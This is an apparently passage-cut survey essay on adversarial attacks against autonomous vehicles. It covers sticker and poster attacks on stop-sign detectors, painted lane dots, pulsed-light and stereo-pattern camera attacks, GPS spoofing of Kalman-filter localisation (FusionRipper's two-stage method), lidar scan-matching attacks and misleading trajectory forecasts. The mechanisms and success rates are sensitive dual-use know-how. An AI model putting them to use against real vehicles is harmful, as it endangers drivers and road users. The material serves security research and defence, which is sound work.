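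Eykholt and colleagues, whose paper came out the same year and appeared at a conference in 2018, showed that such patterns were possible, at least against classifiers. A few black and white stickers on a real stop sign made their network classify it as a "speed limit 45" sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. A printed poster over the whole sign succeeded in all the stationary and driving tests. Stickers also fooled a second network in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames. Eykholt and colleagues had built both networks themselves, and the networks had 91% and 95.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Both received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a street scene.

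This difference became the next point of dispute. As *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts, the researchers who had seen no need to worry tried Eykholt and colleagues' altered signs on the best detectors of the time, and the detectors weren't fooled. They published the result in October 2017 as *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Two months later, three of the researchers changed their position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) misled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though they needed large changes to do it. Some of their patterns also worked on physical objects. They found this surprising because a detector has to place its own box around the sign and can't do so very precisely, which ought to disrupt a carefully aligned pattern.

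Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a later success, ShapeShifter, which used a version of the averaging method to make Faster R-CNN consistently report altered stop signs as other objects. The early sceptics were right about the attacks that existed when they wrote, and right that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, but later attacks overcame that difficulty.

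### From signs to lane markings

If a patch on the road makes a lane-keeping system steer slightly left, the camera takes its next image from a slightly different position, and the patch has to work from there too. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, therefore optimised a patch over a sequence of frames, where each frame depends on how the earlier ones changed the car's steering. In preliminary tests, the patch made a current lane-keeping system steer across the lane boundary in as little as 1.3 seconds. A car at 60 mph covers about 35 metres in that time, and its driver has little chance to notice and correct the problem.

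*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes the full version of this work, the Dirty Road attack. Khan and colleagues report that its tests used OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and a dataset of real driving. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that the patch caused steering errors that took the vehicle off the road or into a collision.

In a much simpler attack, Jing and others (2021) painted three white dots on the road, either where a lane line ended or in a gap between two lines. The lane detector took the dots for a real marking, and the car followed them towards the opposite lane. As their title, *Too Good to Be Safe*, suggests, a detector sensitive enough to pick up worn or broken lane lines can also pick up a false one.

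Jing's study is one of only three in Shen and colleagues' survey that ran a system-level test on a real vehicle, here with the driving software controlling the steering. Two other surveys, by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, class the attack as black-box, while Shen and colleagues class it as grey-box because it used the detector's confidence scores. Either way, it needed less inside knowledge than most camera attacks. Three white dots also have little in common with thousands of tiny, coordinated pixel changes, so perception can be easy to fool in ways that the linear example doesn't capture.

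### Camera attacks in 2025 and 2026

Research on camera attacks has continued, with targets that are more like the systems in current cars. Many newer designs combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. Gupta and Passerone describe two attacks on camera-based 3D detection of this general kind. AdvRoad uses posters that resemble the road surface to make detectors report objects that don't exist. SABER places specially designed objects near a vehicle, without touching it, and makes several bird's-eye-view detectors less accurate. Its success suggests that these detectors depend too much on the context around an object. In October 2026, *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* added camouflage to the attacks on such systems.

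Other attacks are designed to escape human notice. Gupta and Passerone cite retroreflective patches on traffic signs, which look harmless by day but cause misreadings at night when headlights strike them. GhostStripe exploits the fact that many cameras read an image row by row. It uses rapidly flickering LEDs to leave coloured stripes across the image that make the software misread a sign, while people see nothing unusual. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) considers damage to the camera lens.

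Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, attacked an earlier stage, where the camera builds its image. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for bright areas and long ones for dark areas, and merge them into one high-dynamic-range image. The merging only works well if the light stays constant. An attacker's light pulses fall unevenly across the exposures, so the camera merges exposures that don't match. The result can be darker than an ordinary image of the scene, even though the attack adds light.

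Domeke and colleagues tested this on eight cameras, and the effects varied widely. Extreme darkening affected 50.0% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a home security camera. The security camera switched to its low-visibility mode in all ten trials with the pulsed light and in none of the control trials, which used steady light or light flashing at random frequencies.

They also tested a parked device running OpenPilot. Severe darkening around a traffic cone affected 23.0% of frames, and the display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path warning that had appeared in the control trials. This does not demonstrate an attack on a moving car. The effect was strongest in the dark, at short range and with the light aimed almost straight at the lens, and it doesn't apply to cameras that capture the whole brightness range at once. Domeke and colleagues don't claim to know which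 part of OpenPilot failed.

The experiment still fits poorly with an explanation based on deep learning, because the image is already corrupt before any network receives it. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network. Domeke and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't involve the network either. It discards any exposure that is inconsistent with the others before the camera merges them. In a laboratory reconstruction of night scenes, it detected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases.

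### Satellite positioning is exposed too

Exposure alone does not seem to be enough to attract research. Satellite positioning is also exposed, because its signals arrive through the open air and an attacker with a transmitter can imitate them without touching the car. Yet only three works in Shen and colleagues' survey use fake satellite signals. One targets localisation, and the other two use the signals to disrupt the perception of objects or traffic lights.

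These surveys leave out most of the separate literature on satellite spoofing, which explains part of the shortage. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues suggest another reason. They consider GPS spoofing well studied, with relatively mature methods for detecting and limiting it, which would leave researchers less to discover. But they say the same about physical attacks on lidar and radar, and researchers still publish many of those.

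A defender of the exposure argument could reply that an attractive target must be exposed and must also run on a deep network. Satellite positioning usually meets only the first condition. This version fits the counts much better and explains why researchers so often choose camera and lidar detectors, which meet both conditions. However, it depends on the assumption that software without a deep network is hard to fool. FusionRipper succeeded against a Kalman filter, so a module can be insecure even if few papers attack it.

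### Fooling depth estimates without a deep network

A study of stereo cameras tests the other half of the argument. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference between the positions, called the disparity, gives the distance:

distance = focal length × lens spacing ÷ disparity

To measure the disparity, the software must find the patch of the right-hand image that shows the same thing as a given patch of the left-hand one. Classical programs, which involve no training, compare patches and choose the best match. They make mistakes on repeating patterns because several patches match almost equally well.

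For example, suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and the lenses are 0.12 metres apart, so their product is 84. An object 10 metres away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and get a disparity of 12.4 or 4.4 pixels. The object then seems to be 6.8 or 19.1 metres away.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control this error. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which can affect matching. They tested the patterns on two classical matching algorithms, three deep networks, a system that fuses stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one camera, an obstacle could appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

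The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack also worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

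The classical algorithms and the deep networks had the same weakness. Exploiting it didn't require solving an optimisation problem or calculating a gradient, and according to the university's account, ordinary objects such as a striped fence can cause the same error by accident.

An earlier paper, *DoubleStar* (2021), used bright lights to make the software detect obstacles that weren't there. The software matched one light in the left image with a different light in the right image and calculated a short distance to the false obstacle. *DoubleStar* attributes this error to the algorithms matching features that look alike without identifying what the features belong to.

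Other researchers still find optimisation useful against stereo cameras. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that optimised textures that are simply repeated work well on a computer but poorly as printed patches, and that regular gaps between them improve the results considerably. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) optimised patterns that make a target blend into its background in stereo models' depth estimates. Methods designed for deep networks may therefore give an attacker more control or a less conspicuous pattern, even where a simple pattern is enough to cause an error.

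The stereo results concern distance, so they don't show that a sign reader or pedestrian detector without deep learning would be equally easy to fool. Most published attacks on signs and objects rely on the weakness of deep networks. But the pulsed light, the stripes and perhaps the three white dots work by breaking assumptions about the world, such as that the light stays constant between exposures or that two matching patches show the same object. So Bhupathiraju's group changed how the software handles repeated patterns. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that they try to fix the root cause "instead of just adding more data on it".

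This wider weakness makes perception look even easier to fool, but it does less to explain why researchers attack perception most. Localisation also depends on assumptions that an outsider can break, such as the assumption that the satellite signals it receives are real. If both modules are exposed and can be fooled, the difference in how often researchers attack them must depend partly on something else, such as how much it costs to study each one.

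## The view that perception is attacked most because it is easiest to study

Anyone who wants to attack a camera detector can download the detector, thousands of street photographs to test it on, and much of the attack code. Most other parts of a self-driving system have no comparable resources. On the rival view, papers concentrate on perception largely because researchers work with what is available, so the number of attacks reflects ease of study as much as how vulnerable perception is.

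Khan and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument. They blame gaps in the literature on expensive hardware, simulators better suited to developing cars than to attacking them, and expertise split between signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering. They are mainly explaining why so few people attack sensor fusion, but researchers studying radar or localisation face much the same obstacles.

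### Ready-made methods

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that the attacked model often takes a camera image as its input, so researchers can reuse the many existing image attacks from general machine learning. They then have to get the pattern into the scene, for instance on a sign or a road surface. Half of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed alter surface textures, and they think this method is popular because it adapts the pixel changes of ordinary adversarial examples so directly.

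Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also suggest why their set contains no attacks on localisation or control. Localisation may be hard to simulate accurately. Control software often uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, whereas most attack methods target networks trained on labelled examples.

Neither suggestion explains much of the gap. Their survey included only attacks on deep networks, which alone excludes most work on localisation. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be very common in control. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who test self-driving systems, and 62.5% of those who worked on control reported using classical algorithms. Image attacks are no use against a classical controller because it has no trained network to attack, but that has little to do with reinforcement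 learning.

### What each kind of study takes

Researchers can first test a camera patch on a computer, using a trained detector and a public set of photographs. They compute a pattern, paste it into the photographs and count how often the detector then fails. If the result looks promising, they print the pattern and film it outdoors.

For a radar study, a group usually needs a radar, a device that can produce convincing false echoes, and people who understand the signal processing in both. Public recordings rarely help. In Khan and colleagues' table of studies, only 1 of the 7 on radar used a public dataset, compared with 16 of the 17 on lidar. Fourteen of those lidar studies used KITTI, a collection of camera images and lidar scans from real drives, or a labelled version of it.

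Localisation poses a different difficulty because position errors can build up over time, so separate images are of little use. Researchers need a continuous recording from several sensors, usually a map of the route, a reliable record of the car's true position, and working localisation software to process the data. This is laborious but possible without a car. FusionRipper, the attack that used fake satellite signals, drew on a public dataset of recorded drives and assumed the attacker could choose the false position.

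Shortcuts like this can make an expensive sensor attack cheap to study. Shen and colleagues describe a lidar study that expressed the attacker's ability as the number of false points that laser pulses could add to the point cloud. Once somebody has measured that number on real hardware, others can add the points to a recorded scan without owning a laser. Khan and colleagues took a similar shortcut. Although they criticise the field's heavy reliance on KITTI, they tested their proposed attack on camera and lidar by inserting pedestrians into KITTI images and matching points into KITTI scans. They acknowledge the limits of this test and don't claim that the attack would work on a road.

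Testing a complete car costs far more. Shen and colleagues, citing a Quartz news article, put the price of a suitable vehicle at $250,000, and researchers also need a test site and have to manage the danger of deliberately causing failures. Simulation is cheaper and safer, but researchers still have to modify the simulator to represent the attack. Unsurprisingly, 90.5% of the works in Shen and colleagues' survey included component-level evaluation and only 25.4% included system-level evaluation. Nearly three-quarters stopped at the component level, even though an attack that scores well there may not change how the car drives. Khan and colleagues' newer set is similar, with real-world tests in 15 of 48 papers.

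Perception is easier to study because researchers can easily score a detector's output on its own, by checking whether it found the pedestrian in a photograph. A planner's output is harder to score without simulating what happens next.

### Knowledge that researchers have and attackers lack

Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 66.7% were white-box, 24.1% grey-box and 9.3% black-box. White-box attacks are easier for a researcher than for someone attacking a commercial car, because the researcher can download an open detector with all of its parameters, while the car's parameters are not available to download.

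If researchers chose experiments mainly by what an outsider could do to a real car, black-box attacks should be much more common. The preference for white-box attacks is therefore fairly good evidence that convenience shapes this research. It is weaker evidence that convenience determines which module researchers attack, because they could assume white-box access to any module with an open model. Shen and colleagues saw a shift towards harder settings, with nearly all the grey-box and black-box work appearing in the last two years they covered.

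### Code and research communities

Shen and colleagues looked for public code for every paper in their survey. They found it for 7 of the 34 papers from security conferences (20.6%) and for more than half of those from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences. Only one of the 12 sensor-attack papers from security conferences had public code.

They attribute the difference to hardware, which is harder to share than software, but this can't be the whole explanation. Even without the 12 sensor-attack papers, only 6 of the remaining 22 security papers (27%) had public code, about half the rate in the other fields. Habits in the security community probably matter as well.

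Missing code makes follow-up work harder, as Shen and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce three stop-sign attacks. They had the original code for ShapeShifter, and their version succeeded in 12 of 15 test positions, compared with 11 of 15 in the original paper. They had no code for another attack, Seeing Isn't Believing, and couldn't match its published results, so they simulated its effect by making the detector fail at the rates the paper reported.

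Sensor attacks also attract fewer kinds of researcher. Of the 15 papers that used them, 12 came from security conferences, 2 from computer vision and 1 from machine learning. Camera patches interest all three communities, so they would probably lead to more papers even if security researchers divided their time evenly among the sensors.

Shen and colleagues designed PASS, a shared platform for system-level tests, to reduce these costs, and planned to release all of its code. However, only invited collaborators can get the code through their project website, and anyone else has to request access by email.

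### Drones and speech recognition

Security researchers also attack drones and systems that recognise speech or identify speakers. Shen and colleagues compare their own results with surveys of those fields:

| | Self-driving | Drones | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with system-level evaluation | 25.4% | 100% | 94% |
| Attacks that use cyber-layer routes | 11.1% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Security-conference papers with public code | 20.6% | no figure given | 50% |

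The speech figures are useful because they come from the same research community working with a medium that is easier to work with. Most attacks on speech systems use sound, which researchers can edit and evaluate on a computer. Half of the security papers on speech have public code, and nearly all the attacks test the whole system. Evidently, security researchers will share code and test complete systems when doing so is easy.

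The figures for cyber-layer attacks fit the exposure argument at least as well. Shen and colleagues link them to the communication channels each technology depends on. A drone exchanges data with a ground station and often sends video to its pilot, while speech systems receive audio files and telephone calls, and many of the attacks go through these channels. Self-driving software, by contrast, is mostly designed to drive with the car's own sensors.

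But driverless cars also receive updates to their detailed maps, and remote operators can take over when a car gets stuck. An attacker who controlled either channel could affect driving directly, yet Shen and colleagues found no study of either. The difficulty of studying these channels may explain this gap better than their exposure does, since few academics have access to a robotaxi company's network.

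Drones are also a somewhat different kind of target. Zhang and colleagues explain that a drone depends heavily on inertial sensors to stay stable, with low-level controllers that may run 400 times a second. Cars have to track which lane they are in and rely more on sensor fusion and detailed maps. Some of the differences between drone research and car research must come from the machines themselves, not from how easy they are to study.

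### Whether attacks follow the tools

The convenience argument predicts that attacks on a neglected module should increase after somebody releases an open model, dataset or simulator for it, even though the module is no more exposed than before. The exposure argument doesn't predict this increase.

The prediction module is probably the best test of this view. Shen and colleagues found no attacks on it in their search, which ended in 2021. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* appeared in January 2022. It used recorded traffic from datasets including nuScenes and Apolloscape, and three forecasting models that were already open source. Its code is also public.

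These datasets supply a ready-made score as well as a target. In the nuScenes task, a model sees two seconds of a road user's movement and forecasts the next six. The usual measure is the average displacement error:

ADE = average over the T forecast steps of ‖predicted position − actual position‖

An attacker makes small changes to the recorded past movement and measures how much the prediction error rises. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (2022), a paper on defences, an attack increased the undefended model's error from 1.43 to 5.17 metres on one public dataset, Argoverse 1.

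Attack methods also carried over from images. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used projected gradient descent, a standard image attack, and capped the change to each value in the recorded movement, as image attacks usually cap the change to each pixel's brightness.

Later studies kept using the same models and datasets. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) attacked models from the leaderboards of public benchmarks. *SA-Attack* (2024) used two of the models from the January 2022 paper, along with its search-based attack. The experiment with objects around a parked car, *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), used the Trajectron++ model, which it described as open source and widely used. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness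 Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) also used Trajectron++, partly because it was popular. Of these seven papers on attacks and defences, six use nuScenes and four use Trajectron++.

This is close to what the convenience argument predicts, but researchers may also have turned to prediction partly because they realised it was exposed. Shen and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an attacker could mislead the prediction module simply by driving a car in a certain way, without fooling perception. The growth has also been modest. Zhang and colleagues' table contains only five attack papers on prediction out of 71, so good open tools don't seem to be enough to make a module a popular target.

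In lidar research, at least one tool is clearly linked to later work. In 2017, Shin and others published details of their lidar-spoofing hardware on a website. Lidar sensors had been just as vulnerable before then, but the website allowed other groups to reproduce the design and build on it, according to Shen and colleagues. Those groups included the team behind an influential 2019 attack on lidar perception.

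The evidence on end-to-end driving is less helpful. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, came out in 2017, and six of the seven end-to-end papers in Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' set date from 2020 or later, but so do 12 of the 13 perception papers. Attacks on driving systems were increasing generally, so the timing doesn't show that the simulator led researchers to attack end-to-end models in particular.

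### What people choose to test

Liao and colleagues' survey, which looks beyond attack research, found that 62.30% of the academics in its sample used simulators, while 52.73% of industry practitioners focused on real-world testing. Liao and colleagues think cost and safety explain the academics' preference. CARLA was the most popular simulator, partly because it is open source. An older review, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), found no strong connection between academic research on vehicle security and what industry had put into practice. Both results fit the idea that conditions in academia influence what academics study.

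Another survey result is harder to reconcile with the convenience argument. Among people who tested individual modules, 70% tested perception, 65% tested planning, and 26.67% tested control. If planners were too difficult to obtain or run, far fewer people would test them. Yet Zhang and colleagues' table lists 50 attack papers on perception and one on planning.

The sample may make planning look easier to test than it is. Liao and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and by emailing 5,200 contributors to relevant projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so they probably reached many people who already work with open tools. Even so, a gap of five percentage points among testers is tiny compared with a ratio of 50 to 1 among attack papers. Some of that ratio may come from labeling, because an engineer who looks for traffic situations that make a planner fail would usually call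 the work safety testing, while someone who looks for stickers that make a detector fail would call it an attack.

Perception is also easy to study partly because people already considered it important. They build datasets and open models for problems they think matter, such as detecting pedestrians and vehicles, and these tools then attract more researchers, including those interested in attacks. A count of papers can't separate the effect of perception's original importance from the effect of the convenience that followed. Liao and colleagues asked people what they tested, but didn't ask attack researchers why they chose their targets.

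## The view that localisation, prediction and planning deserve as much attention

Shen and colleagues found no attacks on prediction or planning in their survey. They consider this a serious gap, because a wrong forecast or a badly chosen path affects driving decisions more directly than a missed detection. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) had already criticised security research in *Drift with Devil* for concentrating on perception, with work such as malicious stickers on traffic signs, and leaving the security of localisation an open problem.

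The usual reply is that an outsider normally has to fool perception or positioning first. Shen and colleagues accept that this explains the shortage of papers, but not that it justifies leaving the modules unstudied. The reply also applies to some modules more than others. Localisation takes satellite signals and lidar scans directly from the outside world. Prediction uses the movements of other road users, which anyone with a car can supply. Planning is the hardest to reach, although a real object beside the road can change a planner's decision even when perception detects it correctly.

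### Telling a planner's flaw from a detector's

If a laser makes the lidar register a pedestrian who isn't there and the car brakes, the planner has worked correctly, so the experiment reveals nothing about its flaws. To find those, researchers have to control the planner's input without relying on an error in an earlier component. Shen and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

One is to move a real object, most simply by driving a car near the victim. Perception can then work correctly, and any bad forecast comes from the prediction module. But the attacker can only produce movements that a real vehicle could make. The vehicle has to remain the same type of object, move at a plausible speed and leave a track without gaps.

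Another way is to shift the car's estimated position and watch how the planner responds. Shen and colleagues point out that this works only if the car relies on a single source of position data, such as GPS. If the car combines several sensors, it is hard to tell whether the planner or the position filter caused a failure.

The last method is to send false messages inside the car, for instance from a compromised program that communicates with the planner. This gives researchers the most freedom because the messages can describe any scene, including an impossible one. It also least resembles what an outsider could do from the road.

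### How a filter decides which sensor to trust

A filter usually works out a driverless car's position by moving its last estimate forward with data from the inertial sensors, then correcting it with satellite and lidar readings. Shen, Won and colleagues reviewed two years of papers on this kind of sensor fusion at leading robotics conferences and found that 14 of 18 used some form of Kalman filter.

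How far the filter moves from its prediction towards a new reading depends on K. For a single coordinate, such as the car's sideways position in the lane, K is:

K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance of the filter's prediction and R is the variance of the reading, where a variance is the square of the typical error. The filter moves most of the way towards the reading when P is much larger than R, and hardly moves when P is much smaller.

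Most filters also discard readings that are too far from the prediction to be believable. A common test rejects a reading if the square of its difference from the prediction, divided by P + R, is more than 3.841, so an accepted reading must lie within about 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction. This should stop an attacker from simply claiming that the car is in the next street.

The following example uses invented numbers. The car is exactly in the middle of its lane, and an attacker sends the largest false satellite reading that will pass the test.

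| | Confident period | Unconfident period |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the filter's prediction | 0.05 m | 0.40 m |
| Typical error of a satellite reading | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Typical error of a lidar reading | 0.05 m | 0.50 m |
| K for the satellite reading | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Largest false offset that passes the test | 0.40 m | 0.88 m |
| Error in the estimate afterwards | 0.02 m | 0.70 m |
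| Error after one correct lidar reading | 0.01 m | 0.62 m |

The attack has almost no effect in the confident period. In the unconfident period, the filter gives much more weight to the satellite reading than to its own prediction, and the lidar does little to correct the error.

The next false reading can push the estimate further. Suppose the filter's typical error has grown back to 0.40 m by the time it arrives. The attacker can now place the reading 0.88 m beyond the mistaken estimate, which moves the estimate from 0.62 m to 1.32 m from the true position. The lidar still gives the correct position, but the filter now accepts lidar readings only within 1.04 m of its estimate, so it discards the correct one as an outlier. From then on, nothing contradicts the false signal. Shen, Won and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

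### FusionRipper

*Drift with Devil* presents FusionRipper, an attack on the position filter in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Researchers had generally expected sensor fusion to defeat satellite spoofing, and the paper's first results supported them. Shen, Won and colleagues took recorded sensor data from a real drive and searched exhaustively for the false signals that would push the position estimate furthest in ten seconds. In 76% of the ten-second windows, even the best possible attack couldn't shift the estimate by 0.895 metres, the distance needed to take a car off a local road. On artificial data without sensor noise, no attack shifted it by more than 0.076 metres.

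In 14% of the windows, however, the error exceeded two metres and grew exponentially. This happened when the filter's uncertainty was high or the lidar matching was unreliable. Each factor correlated only moderately with the take-overs (0.42 and 0.44), so neither fully explained them. An attacker can't observe either factor from outside the car or easily cause it.

FusionRipper solves this problem by waiting for a period when the filter is unconfident. The attacker follows the victim in another vehicle and sends fake satellite signals with a small, constant offset. Most of the time the offset has little effect and the car stays in its lane. If the car drifts noticeably, the filter is probably in an unconfident period, and the attacker starts to increase the offset exponentially. The car moves in the opposite direction to the false error, so if the filter's position estimate is a metre too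 far to the right, the controller steers the car a metre to the left.

Shen, Won and colleagues tested this on six recordings of real drives. When the attack could last two minutes, it shifted the position estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. Success took about half a minute on average. On one recording, the two stages together succeeded in 98% of attempts, while neither stage alone succeeded in more than 14.1%. Random false positions succeeded in only 3.7%.

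The headline success rates are for a well-prepared attacker who uses the best settings for each recording. The researchers found these settings by trying many combinations, and the best combination was different every time. When they chose the settings in advance, by a method that took up to half a day, the average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. They also tested the attack by altering recorded data, not by transmitting signals to a moving car. However, five of the six recordings lacked a suitable map, so the researchers gave the filter perfect lidar positions, which should have made the attack harder.

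Perception wouldn't necessarily keep the car in its lane, because in the type of system the team studied, perception looks for obstacles and only localisation can tell that the car is leaving its lane. This is a design choice, and the team suggested using camera-based lane detection as a check. The team reported in Synced (2021) that it had contacted 29 companies developing or testing driverless cars. Seventeen had begun to investigate, and one was working on a fix. The team advised companies to keep safety drivers in their cars for now.

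### The effect of the car's own motion

FusionRipper's analysis found no significant link between the inertial measurements and the take-over effect. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Ghost Navigator*, arguing that earlier work treated the vehicle as if it moved steadily. In their simulated filter, the weight given to the satellite reading (K) rose as the car accelerated. Higher speed also made the position harder to determine from the other data. Turning at a constant low speed made little difference.

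If they are right, an attacker can find a weak moment by watching for the car to pull away from traffic lights, instead of probing the filter. The attack also no longer needs a second vehicle to follow the victim throughout.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared their attack with FusionRipper on Apollo's filter and added large errors to imitate imperfect equipment and slow reactions. Their attack caused an off-road error in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper, and a wrong-lane error in 73.5%, compared with 45.5%. Its timing was also more predictable. Off-road attacks took 16.6 seconds on average, compared with 20.2 for FusionRipper, and no attack took more than 32 seconds, whereas FusionRipper sometimes took nearly 80.

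The same comparison makes FusionRipper look less effective than it did in 2020. Shen, Won and colleagues had reported success rates of 98% and 97% on an Apollo recording, and found that realistic spoofing errors lowered them by less than four percentage points. The 2025 test used errors three times the expected size, which may be harsher than reality, but success seems to depend a good deal on the attacker's precision.

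Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also tested a real vehicle running Apollo, and it hit the kerb. They drove it on a closed road at 1 to 4 metres per second (at most about 9 mph). For legal reasons, they inserted the false positions into the vehicle's data instead of broadcasting them. The test shows that the rest of the driving software didn't correct the position error, but not how easily someone could produce that error by radio on a public road at normal speed.

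### Lidar and camera localisation

A car can also find its position from lidar alone by scan matching. The software shifts and rotates the latest point cloud until it lines up with a map or earlier scans. Matching uses thousands of points, so it usually tolerates some missing or false ones. Earlier attempts to disrupt matching with random laser interference had little effect on the car's estimated position along or across the road.

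Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, looked for the points that matter most for localisation. A car can measure its distance from a long, flat wall beside the road, but the wall looks the same along its whole length, so the car needs a distinct feature, such as the end of a building, to work out how far along the road it is. If an attacker hides that feature, the car's position along the road becomes less certain, even though thousands of good points remain.

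The software chooses the position that minimises the total mismatch between the two point clouds. A matrix called the Hessian describes how quickly the mismatch rises as the estimated position moves away from the best fit. Its smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which the mismatch rises most slowly, which is where the match is weakest. Nagata and colleagues score each point by how much it helps to fix the position in that direction. Places where the high-scoring points lie close together are the most vulnerable, because one device can affect them all. This tends to happen in open areas. In a street with buildings on both sides, the high-scoring points are spread out, so the match still works.

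In tests with a moving vehicle, the attack caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres in all three localisation programs. A car on a local road touches the lane line after drifting only about 0.29 metres. The attacker didn't need to know which program the vehicle used.

The main weakness of the result is that the target relied on lidar alone, with no inertial or satellite data. Nagata and colleagues say this design is still popular because it is simple, and they were considering vehicles with fixed routes, such as autonomous buses. A robotaxi that combines sensors would probably be harder to mislead. In several of the localisation attacks that Zhang, Luo and colleagues summarise, the false position reaches the rest of the system only if the attacked sensor dominates the sensor fusion.

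Attacks on cameras can also give a vehicle a false position if it uses them to estimate its own motion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe attacks with printed patches and with projected light. In the clearest case, a drone uses a camera aimed at the ground to hold its position. Light projected onto the ground creates false stationary features, and the drone drifts. The effect is strongest indoors or at low altitude, so it is a poor guide to how a car would respond.

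Two short papers from a 2025 workshop on vehicle security extend this work. *WIP: Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving* (Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) examines the matching method used by one of the three programs in *SLAMSpoof*. *WIP: Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Miyu Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies tampering with the map itself. This subject is close to the map-update channel, which Shen and colleagues had found nobody studying.

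### Misleading a forecast by driving

A prediction module has to infer what a driver intends from a few seconds of movement. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts half a metre towards its lane line over two seconds. At that rate, 0.25 metres per second, it would move another 1.5 metres in the next six seconds and cross into the neighbouring lane. But drivers often drift like this without meaning to change lanes. Learned forecasting models do more than extend a straight line, but they face the same ambiguity, and an attacker can look for the movements that cause the largest errors.

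*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (January 2022) searched for such movements among paths that looked like normal driving. Across three models and three datasets, the attack increased the average prediction error by more than 150%, so an error of one metre would become more than two and a half metres. In the paper's case studies, a self-driving car relying on the bad forecast could make an unsafe decision, such as braking hard for a vehicle that was not going to enter its lane.

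A path can satisfy limits on distance and speed and still be awkward for a real car to drive. Cao and others addressed this later in 2022 in *AdvDO* by building a model of vehicle motion into the search, so that every candidate path came from steering and acceleration that a car could produce. Their attack increased the ordinary prediction error by more than 50%, and a second measure, which gives more weight to errors that matter to the planner, by 37%. In simulation, the wrong forecasts led a self-driving car to leave the road or hit other vehicles.

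The lower figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 150% because the models and tests differ, but realistic driving plausibly leaves an attacker fewer options. An increase in average error is also a poor measure of danger, because an error of several metres can be harmless if the other car is driving away, while an error of one metre could cause a crash if the car is alongside.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, the 2024 study with objects around a parked car, reports that its attack caused a collision rate of up to 63% on recorded data. The team also demonstrated the attack on a test car. Because the attack works through lidar detection, it is better evidence that prediction can amplify a perception error than that prediction fails by itself.

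Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a similar effect with fake vehicles. To cause an immediate emergency stop, a false car would have to appear within five metres of the victim, and current laser equipment can rarely create a convincing one that close. A false car further away is easier to create. If it appears to be moving towards the victim's path, the prediction module can predict an imminent collision, and the planner brakes hard.

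Under one set of rules for tracing errors through a self-driving system, an attack on prediction has to work in practically every frame, whereas an attack on the tracker can succeed with an intermittent error. That consistency is hard to achieve with a sticker or a laser, but a car that the attacker drives provides it automatically, because the sensors are measuring a real vehicle.

It is unclear how much an attacker gains from this, since any driver can force the car behind to brake by cutting in front of it. A misleading path has the advantage of looking innocent to witnesses and to anyone who later examines the recording. That might matter to someone who wants to damage a company's reputation, but it matters less to someone who only wants to cause a crash and doesn't mind being seen.

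### Planners that stop too easily

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) looked for failures in planning rather than perception. Companies design planners to be cautious, because an unnecessary stop is much better than a collision. An attacker might exploit this caution by leaving ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, beside the road. If perception reports the boxes correctly and the car stops even though the road is clear, the fault lies in the planner.

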